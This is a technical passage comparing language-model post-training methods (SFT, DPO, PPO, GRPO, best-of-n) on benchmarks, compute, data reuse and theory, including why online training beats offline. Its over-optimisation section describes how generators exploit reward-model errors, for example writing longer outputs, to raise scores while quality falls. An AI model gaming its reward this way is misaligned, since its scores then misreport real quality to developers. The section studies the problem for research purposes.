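Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, ran one of the best-matched comparisons. They started from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and gave each the same SFT, on answers that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had written to 6,000 prompts. They then trained each model with DPO, PPO or GRPO on about 7,500 real user requests, with the same 8-billion-parameter reward model as the source of feedback. The table shows average scores on three chat benchmarks, in which language models judge the answers:

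| Starting model | SFT only | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 19.0 | 26.5 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 | 26.1 | 37.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 21.3 | 28.6 | 31.8 |

SFT came last and DPO third for all four models. GRPO was best for three of them and PPO for one. Training the models to write out a plan before answering raised most of the scores and left the order nearly the same.

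DPO's third place is more informative than its results in most earlier comparisons. All three methods used feedback from the same reward model, so PPO and GRPO had no better source of judgements. Bhaskar and colleagues also had the generator write the pairs for DPO, so outdated text from another model can't explain the gap. The comparison with SFT is less fair, because the SFT models were trained without the extra prompts or the reward model's scores.

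The advantage was much smaller outside chat. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the four versions of Llama-3.1-8B scored between 59.7 and 62.1. In creative writing, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.5 after DPO but 60.9 after GRPO, slightly below its score after SFT. The judges of the chat benchmarks may also share some preferences with the reward model, which would help the stronger optimisers most.

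SFT and DPO are easier to compare with filtering in work by Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*. They took 20,000 English prompts, translated them into six other European languages, and had two small models write 64 answers to each prompt. A reward model that had learned from English preferences scored the answers. The team then compared SFT on the translated dataset's own answers, SFT on the best of the 64 samples, and DPO on pairs made of the best sample and a fairly poor one. These are the average changes over seven languages on EuroEval, a collection of tests such as reading comprehension and general knowledge, when they trained on all languages together:

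| Model | SFT on dataset answers | SFT on best of 64 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | −6.3 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| aya-3B | −7.5 | −7.4 | +0.1 |

The last two columns use the same samples and scores, so for the smaller model it made a large difference whether training imitated the best answer or compared it with a worse one. However, the learning rate for SFT was 40 times the rate for DPO. Developers normally use lower rates for DPO, but smaller steps also do less damage to what a model already knows, so SFT might have lost less at a lower rate.

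DPO's gains were clearer in open-ended writing, though they depended on the judge. With one language model as the judge, the DPO version of aya-3B beat its starting model between 55.5% and 66.3% of the time, depending on the language. With a second judge, the range was 47.4% to 54.9%. Zhang and colleagues found the second judge less accurate than the first on a multilingual test of reward models.

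### Memory and computing

Reinforcement learning needs more networks than supervised training. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts four for PPO, which a developer has to keep in step with each other:

| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | New text during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Generator | None | None |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Generator | Reference model | None |
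| SFT on best-of-n | Generator | Reward model, for scoring | $n$ outputs per prompt |
| GRPO | Generator | Reward model, reference model | Several outputs per prompt |
| PPO | Generator, value network | Reward model, reference model | One or more outputs per prompt |

PPO's four networks need less than four times the memory of SFT's one, because two of them are frozen. Training a network with Adam, the usual optimiser, typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages, while a frozen network takes about 2. If every network has 7 billion parameters, SFT needs about 112 gigabytes, DPO 126, GRPO 140 and PPO 252, not counting the intermediate results that training also stores. Most of PPO's extra memory goes to the value network, which GRPO was designed to avoid. A developer can reduce DPO's memory use further by computing the reference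 model's probabilities once and saving them.

These are still large amounts for a university. Bhaskar and colleagues stopped at 8 billion parameters because models of 12 billion or more would have needed at least 16 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

Generating new text is the other step that takes a lot of compute, because a network can process all the tokens of an existing text at once but has to generate new text token by token. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter generator on a million sampled summaries. That is about 28 seconds of GPU time for each summary of at most 48 tokens, including scoring and updates. Hardware and software have improved greatly since 2020, but today's reasoning models write thousands of tokens per answer.

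For the largest InstructGPT model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day), and reinforcement learning with PPO took 60. The PPO stage therefore used about 12 times as much compute as SFT, but only 1.6% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* puts the compute for PPO at four to eight times that for DPO.

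Best-of-n moves computation from training to use, because the system has to write several answers to every question. Nakano and colleagues found that a moderate number of samples gave the best results for a given amount of computation, and that the best number was higher for larger models. They used 4 samples for their smallest model, 16 for the middle one and 64 for the largest. Reinforcement learning was more useful when little computation was available for each answer.

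### Tuning and old data

PPO also takes more engineering time. Xu and colleagues had to find the right settings before it beat DPO, and Stiennon and colleagues got better results when they gave the value network its own weights instead of having it share the generator's.

Bhaskar and colleagues found that when they skipped SFT and trained models directly, a method that worked on one model could fail on another. Qwen2.5-7B started with a chat average of −19.8 (one of the three benchmarks allows negative scores). GRPO raised it to 23.5 and DPO to 0.9, but PPO lowered it to −22.0. Llama-3.1-8B started at −28.4, and PPO raised it to 7.3, while DPO raised it only to −24.0. A researcher who tested only Qwen would have concluded that DPO is more reliable than PPO, and one who tested only Llama would have concluded the reverse.

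DPO has fewer settings, but its results still depend on $\beta$ and on when training stops. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* adds that DPO is vulnerable to wrong labels and can learn to exploit response length. Developers therefore tend to reserve it for clean data and for models that already behave fairly well. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends a variant called SimPO as the default for most developers. SimPO drops the reference model, divides each response's log-probability by its length, and requires the preferred response to lead by a set margin.

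Old data is easiest to reuse with SFT and DPO, since both can train repeatedly on a fixed dataset. PPO discards its generated text quickly, after four passes in Stiennon and colleagues' work, but the human comparisons used to train the reward model stay useful longer. Stiennon and colleagues trained each new reward model on every comparison collected so far, from all the generators they had tried. Nakano and colleagues also reused comparisons they had originally collected to evaluate models and choose settings.

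### Fewer different answers

Training on a reward usually makes a model's outputs more alike. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk and colleagues found that on summarisation and instruction-following, models trained with RLHF gave much less varied outputs for the same prompt than models trained with SFT, but performed better on unfamiliar prompts.

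Whether this is a loss depends on the use. Someone asking who the president of South Africa is wants one answer, while someone asking for ten story ideas wants ten different ones. Diversity also matters for any method that samples repeatedly. In the three-answer example, suppose reinforcement learning has produced a generator that always writes B (correct but rambling). Its average score is 1, compared with 0.5 for the original generator, but its best answer in 64 samples is still B. The original generator has a 99.9% chance of writing A (correct and clear) at least once in 64 samples, so its best answer is almost always better despite its lower average.

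Nakano and colleagues suggest this loss of variety as one reason best-of-n added so little to their PPO generator. The KL penalty helps preserve variety, but it also limits how far the average score can rise.

### Over-optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated over-optimisation, in which a generator exploits the reward model's errors. They trained several generators on one early reward model, using penalties of different strengths. With light training, raters liked the summaries more. With heavier training, the predicted score kept rising but the raters' opinion fell, until the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

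The strength of the penalty is hard to choose in advance. In the same project, reducing $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the generator's divergence from the reference model from 3.8 to 19. The reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the largest reward model scored the improved version higher only about two thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it about three quarters of the time. A generator can exploit such a bias by writing more.

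Human judgements are too expensive to map the whole rise and fall in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton got round this in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. Their experiment worked as follows:

1. The stand-in, or *gold* reward model, labels pairs of outputs.
2. Smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learn from those labels.
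3. The generator optimises a proxy's score, through either best-of-n or PPO.
4. The gold model scores the results, which shows how much "true" quality the generator has gained or lost.

They measured the distance that the generator had moved as the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. Two simple formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

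The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ is how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ is how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks, but every fitted curve eventually turned down.

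These curves don't mean that one method is safer at a given divergence, because PPO diverges more than best-of-n for the same reward. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that the two methods produced summaries of similar quality when their average reward was the same, even though PPO had moved much further from the supervised model. Their final PPO generators had divergences of 14 and 18, while best-of-512 reached 5.2. Best-of-n would need over 3 million samples per prompt to reach 14.

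Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found that adding a KL penalty to PPO didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, and that the penalty acted much like stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend on their settings, but it fits the view that the penalty limits the damage from a reward model's faults without correcting them.

DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO, IPO and SLiC at three model sizes and found the same rise and fall in quality as the generator moved away from the reference model. Quality sometimes began to fall before the first pass through the training data was complete. Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. Under ideal conditions, any generator that RLHF reaches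 by exploiting errors in its reward model also minimises the DPO loss. DPO also provides no separate predicted score to compare with human judgements during training, so developers who use it have one less warning sign.

Optimising a reward can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Strengthening the KL penalty didn't fully fix this. Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the PPO stage worked better, although some losses remained.

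### What developers do now

Developers no longer choose one method. They combine several, and their technical reports describe broadly similar stages. Meta's pipeline for the Llama 3 models of 2024 repeated rounds of SFT on outputs that a reward model had selected, followed by DPO. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1, a model trained to reason at length, describes four stages:

1. SFT on a small set of worked examples.
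2. Reinforcement learning with GRPO on problems whose answers a program can check.
3. SFT on filtered outputs from the resulting model, mixed with other data.
4. More reinforcement learning, with checkable rewards for reasoning and learned reward models for general requests.

In Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3, training also ends with reinforcement learning on a mixture of checkable and learned rewards. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards for its Olmo 3 models. Newer models such as GLM-5 and Kimi K3 were trained without the KL penalty. The companies behind the leading closed models publish much less about their training, so the open reports may not describe the whole industry.

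Checkable rewards are harder to exploit than learned ones, but they can't replace them. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems alone, on chat requests alone, or on an equal mixture:

| Training after SFT | MATH-500 (mathematics) | WildBench (chat) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | −10.6 |
| Mathematics, checkable reward | 21.5 | −7.4 |
| Chat, learned reward | 18.8 | 33.2 |
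| Equal mixture | 21.4 | 28.8 |

Checking answers to mathematics problems improved chat very little. The mixture kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics and most of the gain in chat.

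## If a reward model adds no information, why can the two-stage route do better?

In most direct tests, generators trained against a reward model did better than generators trained only on the preference comparisons. This is odd, because all of the reward model's information about human preferences comes from those same comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) states the puzzle using the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem from information theory that no calculation on a dataset can increase the information it contains about its source.

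Suppose the majority of raters is equally likely to prefer B or C, and one rater's vote matches the majority 73% of the time. That vote provides 0.16 bits of information about the majority's preference. A reward model that always reproduces the vote also provides 0.16 bits, and one that reverses it a tenth of the time provides 0.10. Having the reward model score new answers from the generator adds no information either, because no person has judged those answers. The reward model also has knowledge from pretraining, but if the generator starts from the same pretrained network, direct training can use that knowledge too.

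The inequality describes what an ideal learner could extract with unlimited computation. A sorted phone book contains no more information than a shuffled one, but it is much easier to use. The question is which limitation of real training the reward model helps overcome.

### When both routes reach the same generator

Swamy and colleagues first prove that in an idealised case there is nothing to overcome. They leave out the reference model and replace the KL penalty with a reward for *entropy*, which measures how varied the outputs are. Any generator then doubles as a reward model, with $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ as its score for an output. The proof has three steps:

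1. Direct training looks for the generator whose log-probabilities, used as Bradley–Terry scores, make the raters' choices most likely. Call it $\hat\pi$.
2. Reward-model training looks for the scores that make the same choices most likely. If the reward model can represent exactly the scores that generators can, both searches minimise the same loss over the same set, so the reward model learns $r(x, y) = \log \hat\pi(y \mid x)$.
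3. Reinforcement learning looks for the generator with the highest average score plus entropy. Its probabilities are proportional to $e^{r(x, y)}$, which equals $\hat\pi(y \mid x)$. It therefore returns the generator that direct training had already found.

For example, suppose the comparisons imply that A scores 1 point higher than B, and B scores 1 point higher than C. Direct training gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, whose logarithms are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. If a reward model learns those logarithms as its scores, reinforcement learning exponentiates them and gets the same probabilities.

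A second theorem adds the reference model back and shows that RLHF and DPO also reach the same generator if the generator can represent the best solution. Both theorems assume exact optimisation, but they hold for any set of comparisons, however small or unrepresentative. A shortage of data therefore can't explain the gap by itself.

The 2025 version of the paper has a similar result for demonstrations. SPIN, a method from 2024, treats each demonstration as the winner of a comparison and the generator's own sample as the loser. With a linear version of SPIN's loss, the average update is the same as the SFT update. The generator's samples contribute nothing to it, for the same reason that a constant baseline doesn't change the average policy gradient.

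New samples can still help when the theorems hold. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which the reward model and the generator have the same limits, so RLHF and DPO reach the same solution. DPO on pairs sampled from the current generator, however, reaches a better one. This is consistent with the equivalence if people label the new pairs, because their labels are new information.

### A controlled comparison

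To find out whether the equivalence holds in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, on the Reddit summaries and comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. They kept the two routes as similar as they could:

1. SFT on human-written summaries produced one starting model.
2. From that model, the team trained a generator with DPO and a separate reward model, both on the same 93,000 or so comparisons.
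3. For the online route, a generator wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model ranked them.
4. DPO, with the same settings as before, trained the generator to prefer the top summary to the bottom one.

GPT-4o then compared the results with human-written summaries. The later conference submission of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, averaged over three runs:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
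|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on human comparisons, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO from the SFT model took the same number of training steps as one pass of ordinary DPO, and its win rate was about 6 percentage points higher. Poor tuning of ordinary DPO is unlikely to explain the gap, since the team tuned it until it scored well above earlier published results. GPT-4o judged summaries of 600 posts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. The 6-point gaps are probably real, but the difference between 60.8% and 59.4% may be due to chance.

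Both routes in the experiment use the DPO loss rather than a policy gradient, and the online route samples one batch of summaries before training instead of sampling continuously. The experiment therefore measures the value of fresh samples scored by a reward model. It doesn't show whether PPO or GRPO would do better than DPO on the same samples.

It also changes two things at once, since the online pairs differ from the original pairs in both the source of the text and the source of the labels. Having the reward model relabel the original pairs would have helped separate the two effects, because any gain would have come from cleaner labels, not from new text.

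### Are fresh samples valuable in themselves?

The paper goes through six explanations. The simplest is that judgements on text the generator currently writes are more useful than judgements on text from elsewhere. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) reached roughly this conclusion by eliminating alternatives. They used the IPO loss for both routes and changed only where the pairs came from. The online route's pairs came from the current generator, and a preference model fitted to the original dataset labelled them. As in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment, a separate gold model stood in for people.

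Tang and colleagues used four datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Both routes eventually over-optimised, but online training generally gave better results at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak. The advantage was clearest on summarisation and helpfulness. They tried many settings for offline training but used one fixed set for online training, so uneven tuning probably doesn't explain the gap.

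They then tested several explanations of their own. Neither the narrower coverage of the offline data nor the poor quality of its responses convincingly explained the gap. The gap also remained when they used a loss closer to SFT or larger generators. Offline training did improve when they generated the pairs with a model close to the starting generator, which in effect copies the first round of online training.

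They found that generators trained offline were better than those trained online at picking the preferred response from a pair, but wrote worse responses. Across the experiments, the two abilities had little correlation. This casts doubt on the idea that DPO-style training needs only to learn the comparisons better.

Swamy and colleagues object that this explanation lacks a mechanism. The reward model only predicts what people would say about the new samples, and it bases those predictions on the old comparisons. In principle, one could also compute the best generator for a given reward model without sampling anything. Both points are correct for an ideal learner, but that computation is infeasible for real text, and the open question is what helps a real network with limited training. Swamy and colleagues argue for their objection but report no experiment that rules out a benefit from fresh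 samples.

### Does online training stay closer to the reference model?

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a more specific explanation, based on the KL penalty, which is an average over the generator's own outputs. A method that never samples from the generator can control this penalty only if the comparison data covers everything the generator might write. Online training needs less coverage because its samples show where the generator has drifted. Without that coverage, DPO can allow 90% of the probability to end up on an answer that appears in no comparison, as in an example from Xu and colleagues.

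Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap, but think it can't explain all of it. When Song, Swamy and colleagues added a penalty to DPO based on the generator's own samples, the gap narrowed but didn't close. SimPO has no reference model and still performs well. Online methods have also done better on tasks where staying near the starting model has little value.

Their last argument is weaker. They point out that both routes in the main experiment use the same regulariser, the one built into the DPO loss. But that loss acts only on the outputs in its training pairs. If those outputs come from the generator itself, the loss regularises the kind of outputs it produces. The coverage account therefore predicts a gap between the two routes even when their losses are identical.

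### Is the optimisation easier, or the data more varied?

Offline training may also get stuck in a poor solution more easily, as Xu and colleagues suggested. Swamy and colleagues reply that their two routes minimise the same loss on the same number of pairs, so it is unclear why one should be easier. They also consider whether the new samples might make the solution quicker to find, just as extra clues make a Sudoku quicker to solve even if the original clues already determine the answer.

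To test this, they nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training. The win rate barely moved, rising from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. This is good evidence that still more pairs wouldn't help. But the first batch could still have helped by providing extra clues, if that benefit had already run out.

Reward models might also make better use of varied data than generators do. The human comparisons came from a mix of sources, so the team tested this with a narrower dataset, in which the SFT model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o picked the winner. Online DPO still did better. With the smaller model, ordinary DPO on these pairs won 56.8% of the time, compared with 58.8% for online DPO starting from the SFT model and 65.2% for online DPO starting from the DPO model.

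Swamy and colleagues emphasise the last figure, because if the data has little variety, variety is unlikely to explain a gain of 8.4 points. However, the first two figures differ by only 2 points, compared with 6.4 points on the human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues find the smaller gap unsurprising, because online training now mostly relabels summaries from the same model. But it also suggests that much of the original gap arose because the human comparisons covered other writers' text, which supports Tang and colleagues. The 65.2% generator also had an extra stage of training, and the paper gives no two-pass DPO result on this dataset for comparison.

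### Do reward models generalise better?

In the three-answer example, the best answer, A, appears in none of the comparisons. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that online training helps most in such cases, where the answers the reward model scores highest are outside the data. They favour training on the generator's own samples and using *negative gradients*, which lower the probability of bad samples. This explanation assumes that the reward model scores A correctly, and therefore that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar outputs than generators do.

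Swamy and colleagues tested this by training three kinds of judge from the same starting model and comparisons. They were an ordinary reward model, a generator whose log-probability served as the score, and DPO's implicit reward. The table shows the likelihood they gave to held-out human choices, where a judge that always predicted 50% would get 0.5:

| Judge | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
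|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Generator's log-probability | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |

These figures partly reflect how far apart each judge's scores are, as well as whether it ranks the summaries correctly. The reward model also trained at ten times DPO's learning rate. But the judges came in the same order when each was used to pick the best of up to 25 new summaries, a test that depends only on ranking.

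So the separate reward model did generalise better. Swamy and colleagues don't reject this explanation, but they consider it incomplete because it doesn't account for why two judges with the same data and starting weights should differ even on familiar kinds of text.

### When judging is simpler than writing

They argue that a reward model, which only has to judge answers, can be simpler than a model that generates the answers it would rate highest. Checking a completed Sudoku is usually easier than solving one, and computer scientists widely believe that for many problems no method of solving can be as fast as checking. This difference in difficulty is called the *generation–verification gap*.

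Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. A model that judges routes needs to learn only one rule, that a good route reaches the goal without passing through a wall. It can learn this from comparisons in which successful routes beat all kinds of failed ones. A model that generates routes has to learn which way to turn in every cell, so it needs examples that cover every cell. Once the judging model has learned the rule, a search procedure can use it to find the turns without more human judgements.

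A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. A maze of 100 cells with four directions in each has $4^{100}$, or about $10^{60}$, possible sets of turns. Suppose there are only 1,000 simple rules that a judge might learn, and each has one best set of turns. Training a judge first then leaves 1,000 candidate generators instead of $10^{60}$. In standard learning theory, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The natural logarithm is about 7 for the judges and 139 for the generators, so direct training could need about 20 times as many examples.

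The reward model therefore adds no information about what people prefer, but the two-stage route does assume that a fairly simple rule explains their preferences. If that assumption is right, the route learns more from the same comparisons. Shi and colleagues' result on sparse scores is a precise example. When only a few features matter, a reward model needs far fewer comparisons than DPO.

But developers don't restrict reward models to simple rules. The reward model is often as large as the generator, and in the equivalence theorem there are as many candidate reward models as candidate generators. Swamy and colleagues therefore also have to claim that large neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. Much research on deep learning supports this, although researchers disagree about why. In their published abstract, Swamy and colleagues (2026) state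 that searching this smaller set of generators requires less data.

They also prove that direct training would match the two-stage route if it considered only generators that are optimal for simple judges, assuming the generator can represent all of those optima. Nobody knows a convenient way to restrict direct training in this way except by training a simple judge and then optimising against it.

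### Why DPO's implicit reward doesn't avoid the problem

DPO's derivation converts every score into a generator and back, so it may seem strange that one should be harder to learn. The difficulty lies in what a generator has to store. As in the next-token formula for the RLHF optimum, the value of each option depends on every way the text could continue:

$$Q(x, y_{\le t}) = \log \sum_{\text{continuations}} e^{r(x, y)}$$

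Reinforcement learning researchers call this a *soft Q-function*. Suppose an answer has two words. The two answers that start with "X" score 2 and 0, and the two that start with "Y" both score 1.5. Under the entropy objective, the best generator starts with "Y" 52% of the time, because $2e^{1.5} \approx 8.96$ is slightly more than $e^2 + e^0 \approx 8.39$, even though the highest-scoring answer starts with "X". The generator's first-word probabilities depend on these sums, which a judge doesn't need to compute to score a finished answer.

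Taking a logarithm is enough to convert a generator's probabilities into these values, but converting a judge's scores into them requires solving the whole reinforcement learning problem. On this view, DPO has to learn the solution to that problem directly from the comparisons, even though its loss looks like a reward model's.

### Attempts to refute the explanation

If judging summaries is simpler than writing them, a small reward model should be enough. Swamy and colleagues used reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to choose among summaries from their largest and smallest generators. The reward model's size made little difference, while the larger generator wrote clearly better summaries. This fits their account, but noisy labels could also have kept the larger reward models from doing better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did find gains from larger reward models, although theirs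 started at 3 million parameters, far smaller than any Swamy and colleagues used.

A riskier prediction is that the online advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than writing. The team tested this in two ways, both times applying online DPO to a generator already trained with ordinary DPO.

The first test shortened the output to two words, which left almost nothing to plan. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs and also judged the results. Ordinary DPO won 21.9% of the time and online DPO won 23.2%, a gain of 1.3 points. The gain for normal summaries from the same size of model was 9.6 points.

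The second test made judging harder. It ranked summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary that the models couldn't see. A perfect judge would have to know the hidden summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Ordinary DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO scored 0.352. A second pass of ordinary DPO reached 0.358, so there was still room to improve.

The prediction held in both tests, which supports the explanation behind it, but other explanations predict much the same results. Two-word answers give a generator less room to drift into text that the comparisons don't cover. The team also sampled at a low temperature, which makes a generator repeat its most likely answers, so the 25 two-word summaries of a post may have been nearly identical and given the reward model little to choose between. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model that can't see the reference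 will be inaccurate, and no account of online training predicts much benefit from an inaccurate reward model. A stronger test would vary how hard the outputs are to judge while keeping their length and the reward model's accuracy fixed.

The 2025 version of the paper also varied the number of comparisons. If the judge's advantage is that it needs less data, ordinary DPO should eventually catch up. The gap stayed at about 10 to 12 points across all the amounts tried. Swamy and colleagues infer that closing the gap in summarisation would take far more comparisons than the dataset contains. That is possible, but we would also expect a constant gap if the amount of data had nothing to do with it. The later submission doesn't include this test.

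They claim only to have found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. The models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and the normal summaries were at most 53 tokens long. In some tests, GPT-4o both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so a generator that learned GPT-4o's preferences would score better than it should. Their explanation also predicts a larger online advantage on tasks that need long-range planning, such as long conversations or software agents' work. Those tasks would test the explanation more rigorously than Reddit summaries do.

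### A judge that cannot write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of the explanation. They agree that implicit reward models often generalise worse than ordinary ones, but deny that this is because the implicit models must also learn to generate text.

Their proof is short. Suppose a generator has a one in a million chance of writing a correct solution. When $\beta = 1$, multiplying the probability of every correct solution by about 2.7, relative to the incorrect ones, gives each correct solution an implicit reward at least 1 higher than that of any incorrect one. The implicit reward now perfectly separates correct solutions from incorrect ones, but the generator's chance of writing a correct solution is still less than three in a million.

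They confirmed this with a puzzle about *Hamiltonian cycles*, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Such trips are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained as an implicit reward model distinguished valid trips from invalid ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, slightly better than the ordinary reward model's 98.0%. But the implicit reward model couldn't produce a single valid trip, even for the networks it had trained on.

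Razin and colleagues trace the weakness of implicit rewards to their reliance on particular words. An ordinary reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for similar meanings. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of specific tokens, so raising the score of one response may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. In tests of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary reward models usually did better when the team paraphrased or translated the responses. On mathematics and code, which were new to both kinds of model, implicit rewards did as well or better.

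This weakens Swamy and colleagues' interpretation of their three judges. The implicit judges may have scored poorly because they relied on surface wording, which would explain their scores just as well as the difficulty of learning something as complex as a generator. That reliance would also favour a separate reward model in the two-stage route.

But the puzzle also clearly shows the generation–verification gap. Training on comparisons produced a model that could judge solutions almost perfectly but couldn't solve the problem itself. Direct training stops there, while a second stage could at least use those judgments to search for solutions. Swamy and colleagues saw a mild version of this with summaries. The win rate rose when DPO's implicit reward picked the best of several samples from the DPO generator itself, so some of the benefit of a second stage is available without a separate network.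 A separate reward model picked better samples, though.

Shenfeld et al. (2026), in *RL's Razor*, propose a different way that online training could narrow the search. They argue that, among all the solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning on the generator's own samples tends to find those closest to the original model in KL divergence, while SFT can end up arbitrarily far away. They compare reinforcement learning with SFT, so their results don't directly explain the gap between online and offline DPO. The two accounts are compatible, because a generator could be both close to its starting point and optimal for a simple judge.

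The simplicity of the reward model can't be the whole explanation. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments, PPO and GRPO beat DPO on chat even though all three relied on the same reward model, so the gap must come from how each method used it.

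## Is the benefit due to reinforcement learning or to training on the model's own outputs?

Replacing SFT with reinforcement learning usually changes two things at once: the weight on each output, which can now be negative, and the source of the outputs, which is now the current generator. A comparison of PPO with SFT therefore can't show which change helped. But each can change without the other:

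| Source of the text | Positive weights only | Negative weights too |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed dataset | SFT on demonstrations | DPO or SimPO |
| The current generator | SFT on its own filtered outputs | PPO or GRPO |

### Mistakes that build on each other

Because SFT trains on human-written beginnings, the generator gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes, a problem that researchers call *exposure bias*. Work on teaching robots and game players by imitation gives the problem a mathematical form. Suppose a learner makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step while it is still on the teacher's path. In the worst case, one mistake takes it somewhere the teacher never went, and every later step goes wrong too. A mistake at step $t$ of $T$ then costs $T - t + 1$ steps, so the expected cost is at most

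$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \frac{\epsilon\, T(T+1)}{2}.$$

The number of bad tokens grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, it could reach about 125 in a 500-token answer and about 500 in a 1,000-token answer.

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Stéphane Ross and colleagues published in 2011, avoids this growth:

1. The learner trains on demonstrations.
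2. It acts on its own.
3. The teacher labels each situation that the learner reached with the right action.
4. The learner trains again on the old and new labels together, and the process repeats.

If the learner now errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches, and recovering from a mistake takes at most $u$ steps, the expected number of bad tokens is at most $u\,\epsilon\,T$. With $u = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is 2.5 bad tokens in 500 and 5 in 1,000. Shenfeld et al. point out that on-policy learning can do better here even though the same expert supplies the labels in both cases. DAgger's loss is also entirely supervised, so its advantage comes from training on situations the learner itself reaches, not from reinforcement learning.

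The bounds apply imperfectly to text. They describe the worst case, but one clumsy phrase rarely ruins the rest of an answer. It's also unclear what counts as a mistake, because text rarely has a single right next token. Demonstrations can also teach a model to recover from its mistakes. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on long worked solutions that included checking and backtracking, and the stronger models learned to do both.

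The SFT loss offers some protection too, because it adds up the errors over the whole text. If the total divergence between human texts and the generator's texts is only 0.02, the probability of any kind of text can't differ between the two by more than 0.1, however long the texts are. But keeping the total that small gets harder as texts get longer. DAgger needs a teacher who can supply the next word after any flawed beginning, which is much more work than ranking finished answers.

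### Does imitation teach a generator to invent answers?

Goldberg (2023) gives a different argument against pure imitation, which he credits to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. The argument applies to questions that a model has to answer from information learned in training, not to tasks like summarising a given text or writing a story.

Suppose a generator has learned who the president of South Africa is but not who runs the library in a certain small town. A developer then trains it on demonstrations that correctly name both people. For the president, training links the question to a fact the generator has already learned. It has no such fact about the librarian, so it may memorise that one name, which doesn't help with other questions, or it may learn to produce a plausible name whether or not it has the fact. Generalising better from such examples therefore leads it to make up more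 answers.

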